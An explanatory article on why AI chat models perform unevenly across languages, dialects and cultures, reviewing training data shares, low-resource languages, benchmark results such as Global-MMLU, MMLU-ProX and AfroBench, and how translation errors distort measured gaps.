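# Uneven performance of AI chat models across languages, cultures and humanities subjects

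## What does it mean for a chat model to be weaker in a language or a culture?

AI chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. They work in dozens of languages, but better in some than in others, and they also give better answers about some countries and subjects than others. Someone who asks a model a question in Yoruba may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks it the same question in English. How much worse depends on the model, the language and, to a surprising degree, how "worse" is defined.

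### How companies make a chat model

Before a chat model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, but this varies by language. Text in some scripts breaks into far more tokens than English does.

Training then runs in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Given "The capital of Kenya is", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that came next in the text, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more likely. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised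 chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A chat model learns the rules of Swahili grammar and the name of Kenya's capital only from its training text, and only to the extent that the text contains them. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) explains that the model does not keep this text to look things up in later. A fact that appeared thousands of times has a strong effect on the model's weights, while one that appeared twice may have almost none. When asked about the rarer fact, the model may give a false answer that sounds as confident as a true one, unless the product can search the web. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination.

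After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not good at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write good answers for it to imitate. Human raters or other AI models compare its answers, and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. It is also trained on tasks that a computer can grade, mainly mathematics and code. But a rater who reads no Amharic cannot tell a good Amharic answer from a bad one, and a computer that can check a sum in any language has no simple way to check whether a Korean letter of condolence has the right tone.

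Some of what a chat model learns from English text carries over when it answers in Swahili. This is called cross-lingual transfer. Without it, models would be nearly useless in most of the world's languages, because they could draw only on training text in the user's own language. Much of the argument about the size and future of the gaps between languages depends on how much carries over.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

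A high-resource language has a lot of digital text for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two official languages, Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. In two large catalogues of language data for researchers, Dutch had 69 entries and Somali had two.

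Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data each had. They used Wikipedia pages to measure raw text. Labelled data is text to which people have added translations, answers or other notes that a program can learn from. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French, with 2.5 billion speakers altogether. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, 88 percent of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind.

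A language with many speakers can still make up little of a model's training data. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that preceded ChatGPT, learned from 308 million tokens of Romanian and only 61 million of Arabic, according to *Beyond English* (2025), although Joshi and colleagues put the number of Arabic speakers at 300 million. In August 2026 the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, still described the languages of poorer countries as underrepresented online "even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers".

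Records of people using chat models are also a resource, since researchers build tests from them. These records lean further towards English than internet use does. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) drew 600 conversations from a large public collection. English accounted for 76 percent of the conversations, compared with an estimated 26 percent of internet users, and Hindi and Arabic appeared once each.

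*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found no agreed definition of "low-resource". Most of the papers pointed to a lack of some kind of data, but others counted a shortage of speakers, linguists or software, or a language's absence from schools and government. A language can be well off by one of these criteria and badly off by another. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. A language can also stop being low-resource, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Arabic as an example. Yet GPT-3, from only three years earlier, was trained on little Arabic, so a language can be well resourced by a linguist's standard and still make up very little of a particular model's training data.

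### Four things that "worse in my language" can mean

The most obvious complaint is that the model misunderstands what the user wrote or replies in clumsy or wrong sentences. A model can be better at understanding a language than at writing it, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 did better than earlier systems of a comparable type when translating into English, but worse when translating out of it. Performance can also differ between varieties of the same language. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for Algerian Arabic that judged the sentiment of texts better than a general Arabic model did.

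Another complaint is that the model may lack knowledge of a particular society, such as which exam ends secondary school in Ghana or what guests bring to a wedding in Tashkent. This weakness can appear in any language, including English. Hershcovich and colleagues warn against treating culture and language as the same thing, because English speakers do not share one set of customs, and the Nordic countries have a fairly similar culture despite speaking several languages.

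A model can also reason less well in one language than in another. A word problem about trains, or a logic puzzle that supplies all the facts, has the same right answer in German and in Bengali, so local knowledge cannot explain a difference in scores. The model may still have misread the question, which makes weaker reasoning hard to isolate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found models of the time reasoned more effectively in high-resource languages.

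An answer can also be correct and well written but unsuited to the culture of the person who asked. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, whereas an English speaker would find that rude and expect a question. Cultural expectations matter far more in advice about money, marriage or illness. Researchers speak of cultural competence, which, in the definition adopted by *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024), means knowing a culture and being able to use that knowledge in communication.

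Knowing a culture's norms does not guarantee the skill of applying them. A model may correctly say whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand in India, yet miss the point when a user describes a dinner there and asks what went wrong. *NormAd* (2024), a framework for testing such cases, is based on that distinction. The skill is also hard to score. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, models seldom recommended what a culture's norms reject, but they also rarely included what those norms call for. The first finding overstates the models' skill, because a generic answer that ignores the culture will avoid most of its taboos by accident.

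One reply can pass on some of these counts and fail on others. Suppose a woman in Addis Ababa asks a chat model, in Amharic, how she and her brothers should divide their late father's house. The reply is courteous, logical and written in good Amharic, but it gives the steps that apply in an American state. The model might have given the Ethiopian rules correctly if she had named Ethiopia, in which case it had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. She is unlikely to notice the mistake, because nothing in the prose sounds foreign.

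Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on matters such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country, and recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the replies to English prompts used a US framework and 53.3 percent of the replies to Chinese prompts used China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or answered in general terms, but all seven, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat, still favored the country associated with the prompt's language.

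These percentages suggest that models treat the language of a question as a clue to the country, which helps a Mandarin speaker in Chengdu but misleads one in Toronto. They don't measure how often users get the wrong law, because the prompts were bare phrases with no right answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether Amharic, which has much less training text, would pull a model towards Ethiopian law as strongly as Chinese pulls it towards Chinese law.

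English speakers outside the United States encounter the same fault. Wang and Suresh mention a report of Canadian accountants who had to correct AI tax advice that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models), now checks for this fault. An answer loses credit if it defaults to US agencies or US law when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless it prominently warns the user that it has done so.

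### Ways of stating a gap

Even when everyone agrees on what to test, the same gap between languages can look small or large. Suppose a model answers 92 percent of a test's questions correctly in English and 80 percent in another language.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point gap | 92 − 80 | 12 points |
| Relative score | 80 ÷ 92 | 87 percent |
| Error ratio | (100 − 80) ÷ (100 − 92) | 2.5 |

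All three figures are correct, but the error ratio is closer to what a user would notice than the relative score of 87 percent, which sounds respectable. The user gets 20 wrong answers in every hundred, while an English speaker gets eight.

The measures also change at different speeds. Suppose the next version of the model scores 98 percent in English and 95 percent in the other language. The point gap has fallen from 12 to 3 and the relative score has risen to 97 percent, but the error ratio is still 2.5. Users of the other language now see five mistakes per hundred questions instead of 20, which is a great improvement but still two and a half times as many as English speakers see. The error ratio can also mislead when both scores are very high. Scores of 99.5 and 99 percent give a ratio of 2, which one or two bad translations could produce on a test of a few hundred questions.

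Developers tend to publish whichever measure they find convenient. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives relative scores on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, a widely used exam covering subjects from chemistry to law. In the late-2026 table, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models listed, has a relative score of 87.0 percent in Yoruba. The table sets English at 100 percent for every model, so it doesn't show raw scores. If Haiku's raw English score were 92 percent, it would make about two and a half times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English, but only about one and a half times as many if that score were 80 percent. A gap is therefore close to meaningless unless its measure is named, so each figure in later sections appears with the name of its measure.

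### How the concern developed

GPT-3 was a model for English that had also learned other languages. English made up 93 percent of its training text by word count, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledged that other languages remained "an area for further improvement". *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) explains that the data included other languages largely because OpenAI had not filtered it by language. So small a share would seem too little for good results in those languages, especially the low-resource ones. After ChatGPT brought this kind of model to the general public in late 2022, people around the world began using it in their own languages, and the mix of languages in the training data, previously a concern for specialists, became a practical matter for users.

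Governments first treated this weakness as a form of bias. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, they commissioned a series of international scientific reports. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) linked overwhelmingly English training data to "major disparities" in how safe and reliable AI systems are in different societies. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has a table of sources of bias that includes datasets that leave out non-Western languages.

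The 2026 edition narrowed its scope and dropped bias as a topic, but kept the language problem. Bengio and colleagues moved it to the chapter on what AI can and cannot do, under the heading "Performance is uneven across languages and cultures". Their short list of things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do includes performing equally well in languages with far less digital presence than English. This is a stronger claim than the complaint about bias, and in one respect it soon became outdated. The edition drew on evidence published before December 2025. In Anthropic's table from late 2026, the lowest relative score for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model listed, is 98.5 percent, in Yoruba. The score comes from a translated exam that tests command of the language and academic knowledge. The exam would not detect a model that applies American law to a question about a house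 in Ethiopia.

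## Which languages fall behind, and by how much?

On translated exams in late 2026, the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of language. Anthropic's Global-MMLU table, as of November 2026, shows this for four Claude models, listed here from smallest to strongest.

| Language (English = 100) | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
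| Portuguese (Brazil) | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| French | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Italian | 97.7 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| German | 97.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Japanese | 97.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Indonesian | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Korean | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Arabic | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
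| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

Fable scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English, while Haiku scores about an eighth lower. The languages rank in nearly the same order for every model, with Yoruba always last and Swahili and Bengali just above it. The relative sizes of the gaps are also similar across models. Haiku's gap between English and Yoruba is about seven times its gap between English and Spanish, and the ratio is roughly the same for Fable, though its gaps are tiny.

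The differences within Fable's column are too small to mean much. Anthropic excludes questions that a model did not answer or that safety filters blocked, which can be up to 1.7 percent of the questions for a score. That is more than Fable's shortfall in Yoruba. All four models ran at their highest effort setting, reasoning at length before they answered. Someone using a chat product on a quick setting may see wider gaps.

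Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July, acknowledges that "output quality varies by language". It charts only an average score across the 42 languages of the Global-MMLU exam, which hides the weakest ones. If a model lost 13 points in one language and nothing in the other 41, its average would fall by 0.3 points. The card names Igbo and Chichewa among the exam's low-resource languages, but neither appears in the table above.

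OpenAI's 2025 figures for GPT-5 already showed scores levelling off on the MMLU exam, which professional translators had put into 13 languages. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an analysis by the translation-industry publisher Slator, reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, o3, in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Arabic. It did slightly better mostly in languages from outside Western Europe, such as Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba.

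### How quickly the gap closed

In the first years of ChatGPT, models did far worse in some African languages than in English. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives results for several models on questions translated into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, answered 80.3 percent correctly in English, 62.1 percent in Swahili, 27.3 percent in Yoruba and 6.1 percent in Amharic. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 93.9 percent in English and 37.4 percent in Northern Sotho.

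By 2025 the best models had narrowed the gap, but it was still large on a hard exam. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. Each question has ten possible answers, compared with four in Global-MMLU, and many need several steps of reasoning. An AI model translated the questions, other models checked the translations, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages.

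Xuan and colleagues reported gaps of up to 24.3 points, which matches the difference between the best score any model reached in any language (81.3 percent) and the best score in Yoruba (57.0 percent). The gap within a single model could be much wider. In the study's full results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 percent in English and 43.2 percent in Wolof, a language of Senegal. The smaller o4-mini scored 73.7 percent in English and 24.1 percent in Wolof, a gap of almost 50 points.

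Converted to relative scores, the results show how far models have come in two African languages.

| Model | Test and year of results | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's translated questions, 2024 | 77.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-ProX, 2025 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-ProX, 2025 | 94.3 | 71.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU, 2026 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU, 2026 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

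The three tests differ in difficulty, and some of the progress the table shows between 2025 and 2026 comes from moving to an easier test.

### Why small models still lag

A small model has fewer weights in which to store what it learns. It still learns English well because English appears so often in the training text. Yoruba appears rarely, and what a small model learns from it has to share the same limited space, whereas a larger model has room for both languages.

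Xuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, fit this explanation fairly well. Going from 4 billion to 32 billion weights raised the English score from 59.2 to 71.8 percent, the Hindi score from 47.1 to 62.4 percent, and the Wolof score from 5.6 to 26.1 percent. Guessing at random among ten answers would earn about 10 percent, so the 4-billion-weight model must often have failed to give a usable answer in Wolof. Zulu fits the explanation less well. Its score rose by only 8.9 points, less than the English score did, which suggests that adding weights helps less when a model has little text in the language to learn from.

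English scores also have a ceiling, and once a model nears it, further improvements show up only in the weaker languages. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored the same in English as DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company, but 11.3 points higher in Wolof and 9.3 points higher in Yoruba. However, reasoning doesn't help a model that is very weak in the language. When Xuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, its English score rose by three points, but its Yoruba score fell from 25.7 to 18.8 percent.

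Speakers of low-resource languages who are most likely to depend on a cheap or free model therefore get the models with the widest performance gap between languages.

### Languages that the exams leave out

Africa has about 2,000 languages. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 language models of various sizes and found support for 41 African languages.

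*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is broader than any exam in a company's documentation. It combines 22 datasets covering 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, from sorting news stories by topic to translation and school mathematics. A later edition tested models from 2024. The direct comparison with English covers seven of the tasks and 14 of the languages.

| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Point gap |
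|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came within about five points of GPT-4o in English but were more than 20 points behind it in the African languages, so English results are a poor guide to choosing an open model for those languages. On *IrokoBench*, a test in 17 African languages, the best open model reached 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance. AfroBench includes the same questions, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

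The size of the gap also depends on the task. GPT-4o lost 31.5 points on school mathematics but only about six on sorting texts by topic, which a model can often do from a few familiar words. Swahili did best of the languages and Wolof did worst. Swahili also has far more text online, with about 2.4 gigabytes in the collection that Ojo and colleagues consulted, compared with 5 megabytes for Wolof.

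AfroBench also helps show that the recent progress is real. GPT-4o averaged 72 percent of its English score across the 14 languages on AfroBench's four-option exam questions, which come from the same MMLU family as Anthropic's. On Anthropic's questions, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, now reaches 87 percent of its English score in Yoruba. The two tests don't match exactly, since AfroBench's questions cover only five subjects, but the gain is too large for the change of exam to explain.

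On tasks where labelled examples in African languages existed, much smaller models trained for a single task beat the chat models of 2024 by about 11.5 points on average. This is a reason to doubt that general chat models will close the gap by themselves. Coverage is also thin, since 60 percent of the 64 languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets.

Most of the world's languages have no translated exam for testing models and no one available to translate one. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) uses dictionaries instead. Its simplest task asks a model to translate a single word into English, such as the Malay *ujan* (rain), or from English. Because this task needs only a word list, it covers 2,746 languages. A version that adds a sentence for context covers 525, and the tasks built on whole translated sentences cover 211.

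All six models had trouble. Scores rose steeply from languages with almost no Wikipedia articles to those with a moderate number, then levelled off. Indo-European languages had the highest average scores, well ahead of the Austronesian family, which includes Malay and Malagasy, and the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. Scores for translating single words closely tracked how well a model translated full sentences in the languages where Chang and Bafna could compare the two.

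ChiKhaPo is a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026. The six models it tested were small, open and already old. The largest had 13 billion weights, and newer models such as Fable or GPT-6 may not do as badly. Its dictionaries also contain errors. It is mainly useful for showing how atypical the well-tested languages are.

*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a scoreboard from Germany's development ministry and two partner organisations. To keep up with new models, the system runs daily tests of translation, topic sorting, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics in up to 200 languages. English came first in 2025, the large Western European languages scored well, and Swahili scored low for a language with so many speakers. However, each model answered only ten questions per task and language, so a single answer moves a score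 by ten points. The broad pattern across many models is believable, but one score is too imprecise a basis for choosing a model for a language such as Hausa.

### Mathematics and long tasks

Models score lower in some languages even in mathematics, where language should matter least because numbers and symbols carry much of the meaning. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 problems, from school to olympiad level, in 18 languages that earlier tests had neglected. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected the translations. The average score in these languages was 2.15 points below that in four high-resource languages. Greek and Polish were only 0.67 points behind. The largest gap was 4.86 points, in Amharic and in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia.

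These gaps look small partly because all the scores were low. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each model to 2,000 tokens per problem, and many models reached the limit before they finished. Most scored below 20 percent even in high-resource languages, where a two-point drop is more than a tenth of the score. Harder problems also counted for more, with each of the four difficulty levels carrying twice the weight of the one below. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 percent in the high-resource languages and 15.7 percent in the others, but this half-point gap is weak evidence of how it would perform with a higher token limit.

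Hämmerl and colleagues tried telling the models to reason in English and translating the problems back into a high-resource language, but neither helped much. The models that did well were mostly those that were good at following instructions in general, such as putting the final answer where the prompt told them to. So some of the apparent weakness in mathematics in Tatar or Odia may be a failure to finish the task in the required form.

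Companies increasingly sell models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, such as running commands or searching the web. The main public results for agents in languages other than English come from *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance*, maintained by LILT, a language-services company. One of its tests consists of 324 coding tasks written by native speakers in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Serbian and Turkish. In results from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5 percent and GPT-5.4 31.9 percent. Each language has its own tasks, so a lower pass rate in Hindi than in Spanish could mean that the Hindi tasks were harder. LILT's separate collection of 92 tasks in 31 languages avoids this problem by pairing each task with an English translation.

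Another LILT test has models act as customer-service agents in English, German, Korean, Turkish and Persian. One of its measures is the chance that a model succeeds in four out of four attempts, which can widen small gaps between languages. For example, if a model handles a request correctly 90 percent of the time in English and 85 percent of the time in Persian, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed four times in a row 66 percent of the time in English but only 52 percent of the time in Persian.

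A badly translated test can also make a model look worse in a language than it is. LILT had bilingual reviewers correct and adapt a machine-translated version of GAIA, a test of web research and tool use, in five languages. Models scored 20.7 points higher on average on the corrected version. LILT sells this kind of work and has an interest in the result, but a change this large is a reason to be suspicious of any agent score on a machine-translated test.

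### Understanding and writing

Models generally understand a low-resource language better than they write it. In AfroBench, GPT-4o scored 40.7 translating from African languages into English or French and 35.1 in the other direction. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 37.9 and 25.1. Chang and Bafna found the same pattern across their eight tasks, and the direction of translation was one of the best predictors of a score.

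The scoring exaggerates the difference, though it is unclear by how much. ChiKhaPo accepts synonyms in English, which has a good thesaurus, but has no such resource for most other languages, so a valid synonym in Basque gets no credit. AfroBench scores translations by counting matching words and strings of letters. Pomerenke and colleagues point out that scores for translating into different languages are hard to compare, because the measure may favour some languages.

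Other evidence doesn't depend on a reference translation. Yoruba marks tone with accents, and leaving them out can change a word's meaning. Ojo and colleagues removed the accents and other marks from sentences in five African languages and asked models to restore them. GPT-4o scored 54.9 without examples and 62.7 with five, compared with 79.4 for a small model trained for the task. In PluraMath, human reviewers read the models' working as well as their answers. The explanations in under-represented languages were less coherent and often switched to English, so a student might get the right answer but learn nothing from the explanation.

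### Dialects, accents and mixed language

Almost all of these figures are for one standard written form of each language. Anthropic's table has a single row for Arabic, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other's everyday speech. Its Portuguese row is for Brazilian Portuguese. When a language has two scripts, Pomerenke and colleagues test only the more common one. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, but Anthropic recommends the native script "for optimal results".

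Mixed language is harder still to assess. People in Nairobi, Manila or Delhi often combine English with another language in one sentence, but the tests described here have no separate score for such text. AfroBench comes closest because it includes tweets, which are at least informal. GPT-4o scored 63.5 when it classified tweets in African languages as hateful, merely abusive or neutral, and 69.3 after seeing five examples. In one Yoruba case, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled an insult aimed at the Igbo people as ordinary abuse because it detected the rude word but not the ethnic target. It labelled the insult correctly when given examples.

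Models differ much more on speech. *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa in an African language*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports a study in which models had to name the African language in a recording. Google's Gemini was right 96 percent of the time, while two open Qwen models were right 2 and 4 percent of the time. When the open models transcribed speech, their word error rates ran from 85 percent to over 100 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because invented words also count as errors.

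*AfriVox* (2026), a test of speech models on African languages and accents, found weaknesses with unscripted speech and large differences in performance even among languages the models supposedly support. It also shows that some of this is fixable, since further training on three Nigerian languages cut one open model's word errors by as much as 54 percent.

### English does not always come first

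Most researchers assume that models perform best in English and measure every other language against it. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, using short puzzles that need no outside knowledge, about who did what to whom. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The team adapted the puzzles from English into 11 other languages and gave them to three models, 40 times each, and to 40 native speakers of each language.

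| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Ranked by estimated percentage of correct answers, English came sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Only Grok-3 did about as well in English as in its best languages. GPT-4o scored ten percentage points higher in Catalan, which has about four million native speakers, than in English. For all three models, similarity to Spanish predicted a language's score better than similarity to English did.

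Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, yet the models did little better than chance on questions with two possible answers. This doesn't fit the simple account that more training text means better understanding. In Anthropic's table, however, Japanese is level with German. The models given the puzzles date from 2024 and early 2025, and the puzzles depend entirely on grammar, while some exam questions can be answered from a few key terms.

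However, translating a sentence can make it easier or harder if the new language marks gender, or the roles of subject and object, more clearly. Human scores would not show this, because people found the puzzles easy in every language. The result is good evidence that models can misread plain sentences in English and Japanese, but weaker evidence that they generally understand Spanish better than English.

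A few MMLU-ProX results are odd. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better in French and Indonesian than in English. GPT-4o scored 59.9 percent in English, 70.6 percent in Serbian and 45.8 percent in Japanese. Trouble with the format of its answers seems a more likely cause than a real advantage in Serbian.

### A ranking, with exceptions

The table below ranks the languages by exam score. The first column of figures gives the best score by any model in each language, from Xuan and colleagues' main table. The second gives Claude Haiku 5.5's relative scores, which separate the languages better than Fable's do.

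| Language group | Best MMLU-ProX score, 2025 (percent) | Haiku 5.5 relative score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English and large Western European languages | 80.4–81.3 | 97.4–100 |
| Eastern European languages | 77.0–80.9 | no figures |
| East and Southeast Asian languages | 76.7–81.3 | 97.0–97.7 |
| Arabic | 78.7 | 96.6 |
| South Asian languages | 76.2–78.9 | 95.4–96.6 |
| Swahili | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba | 57.0–67.3 | 87.0 (Yoruba) |

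The middle rows are so close that their order could change with the next model or exam. The drop to the bottom rows is large and appears in every test that includes those languages. Thousands more languages are below these and can be tested only with a word list like ChiKhaPo's. Nobody has published scores on them for the strongest models.

Geography is at best a rough guide to which languages fall behind. Afrikaans, an African language closely related to Dutch, scored 80.9 percent on MMLU-ProX, as high as Italian. A small language can also benefit from large relatives. Upper and Lower Sorbian, Slavic languages of eastern Germany, have about 20,000 native speakers between them, but in PluraMath they had smaller gaps than Chuvash, with about a million, or Amharic, with 32 million. Greek was nearly level with the high-resource languages in mathematics but came second to last when the models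 had to work out who deceived whom.

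## Do near-equal test scores show that the gap has closed?

On Global-MMLU, the translated exam in Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba is 98.5 percent of its score in English. This is not enough to show that Yoruba speakers now get almost the same service as English speakers. The exam doesn't fully cover what people want to know, the translations aren't entirely sound, choosing an answer doesn't take quite the same skill as writing one, and the questions aren't quite hard enough to expose a difference. However, some of these faults make the gap look larger than it is.

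### An American exam in 42 languages

MMLU, the exam on which Global-MMLU is based, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English-language sources. One accounting question is about when a seller gives an implied warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales in American states. Translated into Yoruba, the question still tests knowledge of American law, and a model can answer it correctly without knowing anything about trade in Nigeria.

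In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how common such questions are. They took 50 from each subject, 2,850 in all, and at least three annotators read each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought the answer depended on knowing a particular culture, region or English dialect. That was true of 792 questions, or 28 percent. The share was 68 percent in the humanities and about 3 percent in science, technology and mathematics.

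Most of this knowledge is Western. Among the questions with a regional label, 64.5 percent concerned North America and 20.4 percent Europe. Among those with a cultural label, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture, 4 percent South Asian culture and 1.1 percent African culture.

The 28 percent figure depends on a broad definition of cultural or regional knowledge. Annotators were told to include Hume's philosophy, logical fallacies and imperial units, although a philosophy student in Lagos also has to know about Hume. Singh and colleagues also took the same number of questions from every subject, even though some subjects have many more questions than others in the full exam.

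They then ranked 14 models on each kind of question and compared the results with the ranking on the whole sample. On culture-neutral questions, an average of 3.4 models changed places in each language. On culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 did, moving a total of only 7.3 places. Part of this difference arises because culture-neutral questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so a ranking based on them cannot differ much from the overall one. The culturally sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so a model may rise because it is good at history, regardless of how well it knows the culture. However, rankings were also less stable on culturally sensitive questions in a smaller version of the exam with 200 questions of each kind, so sample size does not fully explain the difference.

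The American content makes the exam a good test of cross-lingual transfer out of English. There can be very little Yoruba text about the Uniform Commercial Code, so a model that answers the question correctly in Yoruba has almost certainly learned the rule from English. But the exam barely tests whether a model knows things that people mostly write, or only say, in Yoruba.

### Questions damaged in translation

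A translation error can make the right answer to a test question wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In a French version of MMLU, the English word "Wrong", a moral verdict on someone's behaviour, was translated as "Faux", which means factually false. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In both cases, a model that answered the English question correctly failed the translated one.

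These questions came from exams machine-translated into European languages with DeepL. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63 percent of the translations. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had an error, even after Thellmann and colleagues controlled for whether the model could answer in English. By GPT-5.2's count, errors lowered scores by about 4.3 points overall. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), a separate check of the same collection, found more basic faults, such as blank answer options in at least one language for 327 of some 10,000 questions in one test.

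Human translators make mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, found errors in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, but the German version asked how many are. In another problem, Tuesday had become Thursday.

The program that read the models' answers also made errors. In some countries "2.000" means two thousand, but the program recorded it as 2. It did not recognise Bengali numerals either. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program, then ran the test again.

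| Model and language | Point gap to English, original test | Point gap to English, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's remaining gap in French is three questions. This is the best evidence that a reported gap can be mostly measurement error, and it comes from French, a high-resource language where a gap of 17.6 points was implausible from the start. The smaller GPT OSS 20B really was much weaker in Swahili.

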